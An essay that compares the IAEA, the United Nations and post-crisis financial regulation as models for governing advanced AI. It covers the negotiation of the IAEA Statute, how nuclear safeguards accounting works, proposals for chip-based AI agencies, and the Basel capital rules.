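# Institutions built after catastrophes and what they imply for governing AI: the IAEA, the United Nations and financial regulation

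## The institutions being compared, and what a historical analogy can show

Proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on an existing institution. A popular model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Other proposals look to the United Nations, or to the laws and supervisors that governments created after the financial crises of 1929 and 2008.

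People who ask for "an IAEA for AI" may be borrowing an institutional design, with its inspectors, audits and common standards, or they may be drawing on the precedent that governments, including hostile ones, have agreed to such bodies when the danger looked large enough. The two need separate evidence, because a sound design can be one that no government would accept, and governments have accepted bodies that then worked badly.

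The table lists the institutions that come up most often in the parts of this history relevant to AI. The third column gives the usual explanation for each, which may be wrong.

| Institution | Date | Shock that usually gets the credit | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations (UN) | 1945 | Second World War | Gives states a standing forum, and a Security Council responsible for peace |
| IAEA | 1957 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | Promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks for diversion to weapons |
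| Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) | Opened 1968, in force 1970 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them |
| US Securities Act and Banking Act | 1933 | Stock market crash of 1929 and the bank failures after it | Require disclosure from sellers of new securities; insure bank deposits |
| US Securities Exchange Act | 1934 | The same crash | Regulates trading and sets up a federal commission to police it |
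| Basel Committee | 1974 | Failure of Herstatt Bank in West Germany, 1974 | Writes common standards for supervising banks |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | 2009 | Financial crisis of 2008 | Coordinates national financial authorities for the G20 |

These institutions differ in kind. The American laws bind firms inside one country, and courts enforce them. The Basel Committee writes rules for national authorities to adopt and enforce, but neither it nor the FSB has the power to make them do so. The UN and the IAEA rest on treaties between states. The NPT is itself a treaty and has no inspectors, so under its terms the IAEA provides the checks, as Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts. The nuclear model therefore has two parts, a treaty that contains states' promises and an agency that inspects whether they keep them. Anyone who wants similar inspectors for AI has to say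 what promise they would be checking.

### Shocks, warnings, lags and near misses

A shock is a war, accident, crash or crisis after which governments founded or reformed an institution. A warning is a dated public or official statement, made before the shock, that named the danger that later materialised. Nobody can yet know whether the alarmed statements now being made about AI are warnings in this sense.

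The lag between a catastrophe and the world's response means little unless both dates are stated. The United States made its first formal proposal for international control of nuclear energy less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, but the IAEA was founded twelve years after the bombing. Either interval could be used to measure how fast the world reacted.

A near miss is an event that exposes a danger without causing the full harm it could have. One occurred in US aviation in 2026, when bad data from a telecom line disrupted radar and radio links across the country. Controllers relied on standing procedures, and more than 3,500 airborne planes landed safely over four hours, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an essay on aviation as a model for AI.

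Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. In the nuclear case, the IAEA does this through safeguards, which involve accounting for, monitoring and inspecting nuclear material. Inspectors can report a violation, but enforcement is left to others.

### How the comparison entered AI policy in 2023

Scholars had been comparing AI with nuclear technology since at least 2015. The comparison reached a much wider audience on 22 May 2023, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the company, wrote the short post. They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even human-level AI. They expected the world to eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build such systems.

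Their proposed agency would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train and run models). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed their models and how they secured them. The three thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this practical. They suggested that companies begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what such an agency might one day require, and that individual countries follow. They said the agency should let each country decide what an AI may say, and should exempt models well below the threshold from licences and audits.

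All of this concerns design, and the post does not discuss how the IAEA came into being. On timing, the three wrote that because the risk might be existential, "we can't just be reactive", and they gave nuclear energy as a familiar example of a technology with that kind of risk. They wanted the agency set up before any harm occurred, whereas the IAEA is usually described as a response to harm that had already happened.

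Three weeks later, at a press briefing on 12 June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that he would be favourable to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He liked the IAEA because it was a solid institution built on knowledge and had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create such a body. Press accounts went further than his remarks, which welcomed the idea on condition that governments wanted it. Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023) reported that he had backed a proposal from AI executives, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) wrote that he had proposed an IAEA equivalent himself.

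By July, Guterres (2023) was naming the IAEA as one of several models, alongside the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common technical standards for flying, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. In the same speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, he gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern: the public already had powerful models, AI tools could spread across the world leaving very little trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Two of these are differences from the nuclear case, so within weeks the best-known supporter of the comparison was also giving reasons to doubt it.

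*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, instead starts with the jobs an international body might do for AI, including building expert consensus, setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. It then looks for precedents for each job. For a body that would set standards and perhaps check compliance, it cites the IAEA, ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that sets rules against money laundering. This approach is more careful because it requires saying which part of the old institution is wanted. The paper also brought finance into the comparison early.

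Calls for international governance of AI continued in 2026. In February, Altman told a summit in New Delhi that the world might need something like an IAEA for AI. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that he stressed such a body should be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. Seven months later, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), a former president of Ireland and a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. The head of the IAEA has described the UN in similar terms. In Hindustan Times' *The UN should stop trying to be everything to everyone*, he wrote that its founders had just lived through the worst that rivalry between states can do, and he called shared vulnerability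 the most durable foundation for cooperation, even among adversaries.

### What scholars have taken from the nuclear case

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examined how this borrowing works in the research literature in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", then checked their reference lists for further works. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or proposed extending existing treaties to cover AI weapons.

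Those rules suit Hatz's purpose, which was to collect lessons, but they also favour people who thought the comparison worthwhile. A critic who dismissed it in two pages would probably not qualify. Her conclusion that the analogy is useful therefore partly reflects how she selected the sample.

She sorted the 43 works by the problem they address. One group studies the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control after the war. Secrecy was a problem in this period. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) documented how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He took this as a warning that a laboratory putting off its safety work until just before it had powerful AI would find rivals close behind and little time left. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's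 attempts to keep fission research secret and found that they had limited or ambiguous success at best.

A second group of scholars studies security and strategy. Most of them reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, but they still use arms race theory. Stafford and colleagues combined that theory with the economics of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can raise total risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

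Another group of works covers international institutions and agreements. The IAEA features prominently and draws heavy criticism, and many of the writers would rather combine parts of several bodies than copy one. The remaining works cover safety regulation within a country: how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees reactors, who pays after an accident, and how operators report incidents. Hatz finds this last group quite optimistic, which is perhaps unsurprising because a national regulator can act without a foreign rival's consent.

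Her central finding is that an analogy can be useful even when it supplies no template. It can supply concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reworked the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by being able to attack the infrastructure it would depend on. An analogy can also supply cautions. The usual example is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. History can also widen the range of options that people will discuss. Statesmen once seriously considered handing a decisive technology to an international body, which makes it harder to call a similar idea for AI absurd.

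Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. This seems right for concepts but is only partly right for cautions. If a nuclear policy worked but would fail for AI because software is unlike uranium, the lesson depends on the difference between the two. But the lesson of the Baruch Plan is that because one plan failed, a similar plan would fail now. That holds only if today's rivals resemble the United States and the Soviet Union in the respect that made the plan fail, and anyone drawing the lesson has to show that they do.

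The fact that statesmen discussed a bolder scheme shows only that it was thinkable. Research collected in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* found that radical schemes for international control can win wide support, even from sceptics, but that this support can be "tenuous and fleeting".

### What a handful of cases can show

The political claim, that a bad enough shock brings governments to agree, is hard to test because there are very few cases, fewer than the table suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the Baruch Plan and the years around it, acknowledged that they were reasoning from a single example and that the historical record might be biased. Adding the other institutions helps only somewhat, because the table's seven rows are not all independent. The IAEA and the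 NPT belong to one nuclear history, and the laws of 1933 and 1934 came from the same country after the same crash, so the number of independent cases is closer to four than to seven.

History also offers no counterfactual, as Ord points out. Anyone who says that Hiroshima produced the IAEA is claiming that without Hiroshima the agency would not have existed, or would have come much later, and nobody can test that claim. Other events in the twelve years between the bombing and the agency's founding may also have contributed, including the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test in 1949 and President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which Regroup Playbook credits with leading to the agency.

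Selection bias also affects the list of cases. People who look for precedents start from existing institutions and work back to the shock before each one, so their lists always show shocks followed by institutions. The definition of a shock given above has the same flaw, because it counts only events after which governments founded or reformed an institution. A similar bias affects warnings, because people remember the ones that came true and forget the false alarms from the same years.

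IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* shows how easily this happens. The essay urges governments to act quickly on AI and notes that they did not spend years negotiating when past crises erupted. Its examples are the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, the Financial Action Task Force of 1989, and a more recent forum on corporate tax avoidance that produced a global minimum tax. Yet it also reports that the tax agreement unravelled once the United States withdrew, and it includes only crises after which governments founded something.

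A fair test needs to include crises that produced no institution and institutions that arose without a crisis. The nuclear case contains a partial example of a crisis that produced no institution. The Baruch Plan was proposed within a year of the atomic bombings and failed, and an arms race followed, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in its history of the plan. The IAEA, founded later, was much weaker than the authority the plan had envisaged, as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* mentions in passing. The bombings are credited with leading to the IAEA, but they also preceded the failure of this far more ambitious plan, which a count of founded institutions leaves out. ICAO may be an example of an institution that arose without a crisis. Governments negotiated it in Chicago in 1944, during a war but with no air disaster to prompt them, because they feared that a patchwork of national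 rules would hold back peacetime flying.

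## The case for an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA

After the Baruch Plan failed, President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal. On 8 December 1953 he asked the UN General Assembly to support an international agency, which later became the IAEA. The nuclear powers would contribute some of their fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in bombs, and the agency would guard it and distribute it for peaceful uses. Eisenhower hoped this would also lead, very gradually, to disarmament, since the contributed material could no longer go into weapons. People now cite the agency for its inspectors, but his proposal put off the argument about inspection. He told the Assembly that governments could begin without first agreeing on a complete system of worldwide inspection, a subject that bred suspicion.

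### From a speech to a Statute

Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes in detail how the plan changed over the next three years. Fischer had helped negotiate the agency's Statute, its founding treaty, and worked there until 1981. The agency published his book for its fortieth anniversary, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

The Soviet Union at first dismissed the idea. It wanted all states to renounce nuclear weapons first, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the American plan would spread stocks of weapon-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that Molotov was better informed on the technical point. When the Soviets asked how the United States would prevent this spread, the Americans could say only that "ways could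 be found".

In May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. Early the next year it began drafting a statute with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and later Portugal, most of which it had included because they produced uranium. The eight countries planned to agree on the text and set up the agency before inviting anyone else. On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and offered 50 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors use. Fischer thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. The American threat to go ahead anyway probably helped too, because the Soviet Union would have lost the chance to shape the agency by staying out.

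In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the drafting group, and within eight weeks the twelve had produced a text close to the one in force today. A conference of 82 states approved it that October. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American side, recorded seventy signatures on the first day of signing, 26 October (*Atoms for Peace*, 1957). The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, a little over three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. Bechhoefer later thought the most significant feature of the negotiations was "that they succeeded" (*Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1959).

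### What each side gained

The United States gained a way to attach conditions to a technology it could no longer keep to itself, but its officials were far from confident that the conditions would work. While they prepared for the 1956 conference, they faced the problem that promoting nuclear energy abroad would also spread the means of making bombs. An American task force estimated that a single chemical plant of moderate size would need forty full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran international activities at the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country should drop the policy and concluded that it should not, because suppliers who cared less about diversion would then take over the market.

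The Soviet Union gained a lasting place on the agency's governing board. It also secured a rule it had proposed, which required the agency to bring questions of international security to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, could veto substantive decisions. Developing countries gained a promise of reactors, training and expert help at a time when many scientists expected nuclear energy to bring prosperity quickly. India gained the most. Its delegation resisted safeguards throughout, and its chief negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, complained that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" would dominate any country that accepted help. India could not remove the safeguards, but it inserted a phrase that limited the agency's rights to whatever was "relevant to the project or arrangement".

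All of them could also join with few obligations. The only legal duty of membership was to pay a share of the running costs. A state had to admit inspectors only if it took assistance from the agency or asked for inspection, and the nuclear powers did not have to open their weapons programmes at all. This largely explains why rivals who had failed to agree on the Baruch Plan could agree on the IAEA.

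### The Board of Governors and the route to the Security Council

All members sit in the agency's General Conference, which meets once a year, but a smaller Board of Governors holds most of the power. The Board approves safeguards agreements and decides whether a state has broken its commitments. It also proposes the budget, which the Conference can send back with comments but cannot amend. Fischer notes that in most UN agencies, the conference of all members has final authority.

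The Board's membership follows a formula that India devised in 1956. Ten of the 35 seats now go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and further seats go to the most advanced country in any of eight regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members, with quotas for the regions. The countries with the most advanced nuclear technology therefore have near-permanent seats but no veto. Each Board member has one vote, and under the Statute a simple majority decides everything except the budget and any questions for which the Board chooses to require two-thirds.

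Inspectors who find a violation report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a violation occurred, it must call on the state to correct it immediately. The Board must also report the violation to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights.

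These penalties hurt only states that depend on the agency's help. Economic sanctions or anything stronger are a matter for the Security Council, where a permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or an ally. The Baruch Plan would have ruled out this use of the veto, but Soviet agreement in 1956 depended partly on allowing it.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are mostly bookkeeping that outsiders can check. The details depend on each state's agreement, but in a state that has placed all its nuclear material under safeguards, the system works roughly as follows.

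The state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It gives the agency the design of each plant, keeps operating records and sends regular reports. The state and the agency then divide the plants into material balance areas, such as a whole reactor or one part of a factory. Each area has boundaries where everything that enters or leaves can be measured.

Inspectors cannot be at every site all the time, so they leave seals and cameras behind. A seal on a storage container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera above a pool of spent fuel records any movement. If the seal is intact and the footage shows nothing unusual, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again.

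Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, check the seals, and weigh or sample some of the material. The host government may send officials to accompany the inspectors, as long as this does not delay or impede their work.

At regular intervals the operator takes a physical inventory, and the inspectors draw up a balance for the area:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

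Suppose an area starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships out 280 kg and has 515 kg at the end. It should have 520 kg, so 5 kg is unaccounted for. At a reactor, where the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count, the figure should be zero. A plant that handles powders or liquids hardly ever gets exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap is worrying.

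The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. The agency's timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect that such a quantity is missing. The standard goals are one month for separated plutonium and unused highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which would need much more work before it could be used in a weapon.

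At a large enough plant, bookkeeping alone cannot meet these goals. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel, with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, the uncertainty in its annual balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. A 40 kg shortfall in the books could be a measurement error or the theft of enough plutonium for five bombs.

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, a theft would have to be larger than that to be detected reliably. Inspectors who accept a false alarm in one honest year out of twenty would set their threshold at about 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A theft would have to be about twice the threshold, some 263 kg or 33 significant quantities, to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering the alarm.

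Closing the balance every month helps considerably. The plant separates about 667 kg in a month, and 1 per cent of that is 6.7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But a state could take a little each month. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty over the year is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument causes the same error every month, the uncertainty is 80 kg again. Inspectors at such plants therefore have to rely heavily on seals, cameras and their own presence.

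### Powers that grew and powers that lapsed

Supporters of a similar body for AI often stress that the IAEA started small. Its reach was small, but on paper its inspectors had broad rights from the beginning, with access "at all times to all places and data" that their work required. Those rights applied only to nuclear projects the agency assisted and to whatever else states chose to submit, which at first was very little.

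Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) divide the later history of safeguards into four stages. The agency first developed a basic system, then adapted it to the NPT, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material. After the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency combined its older inspections with new measures. It now plans its work for each state as a whole instead of plant by plant.

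Much of this growth rests on a clause that most delegates thought pointless. At the 1956 conference Thailand, apparently at American prompting, proposed that the agency could apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asked. Fischer remembers that the more cynical delegations found this naive, since they could not imagine a government volunteering for inspection. The conference accepted the clause, but the committee that tidied up the text did not bother to say how the agency would recover the cost. The clause later provided a legal basis for inspections under the NPT and a similar treaty for Latin America, and for inspections of civilian plants that the nuclear powers volunteered.

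Other IAEA powers went largely unused. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 to Eisenhower's proposed bank of nuclear material, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. The bank never came into being, partly because many members of the US Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly and choose who received the material. By the end of 1959 the United States had made its own nuclear agreements with 42 countries. The agency's role as a broker of reactors and fuel shrank to a formality, while its technical assistance, which the Statute does not mention by that name, had grown to about $60 million a year by the mid-1990s.

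The history therefore supports starting with modest powers, but it gives little reason to expect those powers to grow in the intended direction. Inspection grew because states later signed a treaty that obliged most of them to accept it, which nobody could have counted on in 1957.

### The proposals for AI

Sam Altman called for something like an IAEA at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Outlook India, he said that the world urgently needed safeguards and that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He also warned that concentrating the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", which is a reason to want an international body as well as national regulators. But if he is right about the timing, governments would have to move much faster than they did in the 1950s. The IAEA's Statute alone took more than three and a half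 years, and the model agreement for full inspections under the NPT came only in the early 1970s.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) gives the most detailed version of the idea. It describes four institutions for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. National regulators would oversee companies. An International AI Agency would align national rules and check that states applied them. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would stop members from exporting large quantities of advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies might train the largest models in a joint project with companies. Access to chips is the main incentive in all four.

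Belfield proposes three tasks for the new agency that correspond to three of the IAEA's: developing safeguards, monitoring and inspecting, and spreading the benefits. The table compares specific powers, using his proposals for all the institutions except the joint project.

| What the IAEA does | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Writes standards | Common standards for testing models, judging risks and protecting models from theft |
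| Receives declarations of material and plants | Advance notice of training runs above a threshold (about 10²⁶ operations when Belfield wrote) and reports of large data centres |
| Examines the design of plants | Risk assessment before a training run begins |
| Accounts for nuclear material | A registry of advanced chips, each with its own identity and a record of who holds it |
| Leaves seals and cameras in place | Remote checks, using cryptography, on where chips are and whether anyone is using them |
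| Inspects plants | Audits of the largest data centres, and eventually visits |
| Promotes peaceful uses | Shared access to models, skills and computing capacity |
| Withdraws assistance and reports to the Security Council | Loss of access to large quantities of advanced chips |

The IAEA is a closer precedent for an agency that counts things than for one that judges whether a model is dangerous, which is what most people want from the new agency. Nuclear safeguards check whether anyone has diverted material to weapons, and a badly run reactor can pass that check. Safety is a separate function under the IAEA's Statute. The IAEA can write safety standards, but it can apply them only to its own operations, to projects it has assisted, and to others at a state's request. Belfield uses the word "safeguards" for both kinds of check, which makes the precedent for testing models look stronger than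 it is.

Belfield would build the agency in five steps. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would first run their own evaluations, then share methods and results through their existing network. International summits would turn the shared methods into agreed standards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks on whether companies had published the documents they promised, and remote checks and visits to data centres would come later. Belfield defends this slow start by pointing to the IAEA, whose first guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

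Part of the scheme relied on an American executive order that President Trump has since revoked, in January 2025. But the first step has largely happened, because British and American government institutes now test frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies.

Belfield answers three objections. The first is that AI is intangible. He replies that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, and that the chips come from a supply chain more concentrated than the one for nuclear equipment. The second is that the IAEA is a failure. He replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful. The third is that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. He replies that the main states already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing will provide firmer evidence.

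The record of the 1950s suggests a better answer to this last objection, because governments did not agree then either. Moscow thought the plan would spread the bomb, India likened safeguards to domination, and France resented American efforts to keep it from building a bomb of its own. According to Fischer, the two superpowers began to share the goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only in the early 1960s. Governments came together in 1956 mainly because they were promised benefits, but also because the terms required little of the strongest states. Governments could probably form an AI agency on similar terms without any consensus about the danger, but it might then have no authority over the companies that people most want it to inspect.

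The proposal depends on its chip incentive, and the nuclear history is less encouraging on this point. Fischer judged that countries sought nuclear weapons according to their own sense of their security needs, and that neither the American attempt to keep a nuclear monopoly nor the later export controls decided which countries did so. If AI is similar, the offer of chips would influence buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia more than it would influence China. Belfield himself expects that the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The eight-nation group of 1955 also began among friends, and their main rival, the Soviet Union, soon joined. But the Soviet Union was joining a body that promised to distribute nuclear technology, whereas China would be dealing with countries that already restrict its access to chips. Belfield replies that his agreement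 would at least offer China a way to have those restrictions loosened.

He also says that the case for an agency built around chips and data centres would be much weaker if progress stopped depending so heavily on computing power, or if companies learned to train frontier models across many scattered sites.

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, made a more modest proposal in July 2026. He argued that the UN has concentrated on how people use AI and has no meaningful presence where companies make it. The British and American institutes can examine new models, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. He points to a recent case in which the American government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model for everyone, then released it to about a hundred American institutions, although the consequences were global. He wants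 to start with a small UN evaluation unit that uses the UN's existing staff and computing resources. Companies would extend to this unit the voluntary agreements they already honour in London and Washington. In return, they would gain a credential recognised in more countries and perhaps avoid having to make separate national deals.

This could begin without a new treaty, which is its main attraction. But Accascina's account of the precedent is too generous. He writes that the IAEA came about because Washington and Moscow decided it was better to be visible to each other than opaque. The Statute gave them very little visibility, since neither had to let inspectors into its own plants. Fischer writes that the agency was essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race for nearly forty years. The five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT still accept safeguards only under voluntary offers.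 The agency's conclusions for 2024 covered material in "selected facilities" in those countries, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to start with inspections in the most powerful states, where the IAEA has always had the least access.

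## The case for rules and supervisors modelled on financial regulation

Financial supervisors have the kind of access that the IAEA lacks in the strongest states. American regulators can send examiners into the largest American banks, demand their records and limit what they pay their shareholders. Those banks are private companies that compete across borders, as the leading AI developers are. Governments mostly built this system by passing national laws first and setting international standards later, and they built much of it after shocks in 1929, 1974 and 2008.

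### After 1929: disclosure, insurance and a commission

The American stock market crashed in October 1929, and more than 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The Senate's banking committee began investigating Wall Street in 1932 but achieved little until January 1933, when it hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former New York prosecutor. Pecora questioned bankers in public about their records. In February he examined Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, who admitted that he had avoided income tax for 1929 by selling shares to his wife at a loss. The hearings also revealed that the bank's securities company had sold Peruvian bonds to American investors after its own staff had reported that Peru was a bad risk. Mitchell resigned within days. The hearings gave Congress specific abuses to legislate against while banks were closing across the country.

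Congress passed the Securities Act in May 1933, three years and seven months after the crash. Anyone selling new securities to the public had to register them with the federal government and give buyers a prospectus describing the company's finances, its managers and what it would do with the money. Sellers were liable for false statements. Officials checked that the disclosure was complete but did not judge whether the investment was good. They therefore did not have to predict which companies would fail, which they had no reliable way of doing.

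The Banking Act followed in June 1933. It gave deposit-taking banks a year to give up most of their underwriting and dealing in securities, so that they could no longer use their reputation as deposit banks to sell bonds like the Peruvian ones. J.P. Morgan chose to keep its deposits, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. The Act also created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which from January 1934 insured each depositor for up to $2,500. Runs set off by rumours had brought down many sound banks, and insured depositors have little reason to join one. State banks outside the Federal Reserve System, the American central bank, had to satisfy federal examiners before they could join the insurance scheme. These banks accepted supervision to get a benefit they wanted, as countries did with the IAEA's technical assistance.

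The Securities Exchange Act of June 1934 covered trading in securities that companies had already issued. It banned manipulating prices, required listed companies to file regular reports, and let the Federal Reserve limit how much people could borrow to buy shares. Congress set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the Act. No more than three of its five members could belong to one party, and Pecora was one of the first members.

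### After Herstatt: a committee without legal powers

These laws applied only in the United States, while banks increasingly did business across borders. On 26 June 1974, West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trading, at the end of the German business day, when it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutsche marks and were waiting for dollars in return. Herstatt's agent bank in New York stopped paying out, so the dollars did not arrive, and no regulator had been responsible for both the mark and the dollar payments.

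At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries created what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee has no founding treaty, and the standards it sets take effect only when national authorities adopt them. Its first agreement, in 1975, divided the work of supervising international banks between the country where a bank has its headquarters and the countries where it operates, so that no foreign branch would escape supervision.

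A common rule on capital came much later, in 1988, and had little to do with Herstatt. In 1982 Mexico and then other Latin American countries stopped paying their debts on time, which exposed how little capital many large banks held. The US Congress wanted American banks to hold more, and the banks complained that foreign rivals, especially in Japan, would then undercut them. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint standard. The Committee's other members faced the possibility that their banks would have to meet it to operate in New York and London. Within a year the Committee had published a proposal for all its members.

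### After 2008: larger buffers and planned failures

The failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 set off a panic among banks that mostly met the capital standards of the time. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) points out that the reported capital of the institutions that failed had given no sign of trouble. The reforms that followed therefore dealt with the quality of capital as well as the amount, and with how one bank's trouble spreads to others.

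In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) out of a weaker forum founded in 1999. Part of the FSB's job is to watch for risks that cross borders. According to the FSB (2026), its members now include authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and it consults about 70 more through regional groups.

The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act created a council of regulators that can place large financial companies other than banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It also made two newer practices compulsory for the largest banks.

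In a stress test, regulators describe a hypothetical recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and share prices, and estimate how much each bank would lose. In the first such exercise, in spring 2009, American regulators tested 19 banking groups and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75bn of capital. The result was useful because it gave a specific amount for each of the ten to raise.

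The other was the resolution plan, or living will, in which a bank explains how it could go bankrupt without bringing down the rest of the financial system. Regulators can reject a plan, and in April 2016 they rejected plans from five of the eight largest American banks. A bank that does not fix its plan can face higher capital requirements and, eventually, an order to sell parts of its business.

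### How the capital ratio works

The Basel Committee agreed its own response, Basel III, in 2010. The central requirement is a ratio:

capital ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity is broadly the money that shareholders have put in plus the profits the bank has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, each multiplied by a weight that reflects its risk. Under the simple weights of 1988, loans to the governments of rich countries counted at 0 per cent, home mortgages at 50 per cent and loans to companies at 100 per cent. A bank with 200bn of government bonds, 400bn of mortgages and 300bn of company loans would have 900bn of assets, but risk-weighted assets of 0 + 200 + 300 = 500bn.

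Basel III requires banks to hold common equity worth at least 4.5 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent, for a total of 7 per cent. A bank with 500bn of risk-weighted assets therefore needs 35bn. If it has exactly that much and loses 5bn while its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its ratio falls to 6 per cent. The bank stays open because it is still above the minimum, but it has used part of its buffer, so it faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. At 6 per cent, it may pay out no more than 40 per cent of its earnings. The limit tightens as the ratio falls and ends once the buffer is rebuilt. Because these rules are set in advance, nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to impose the limit.

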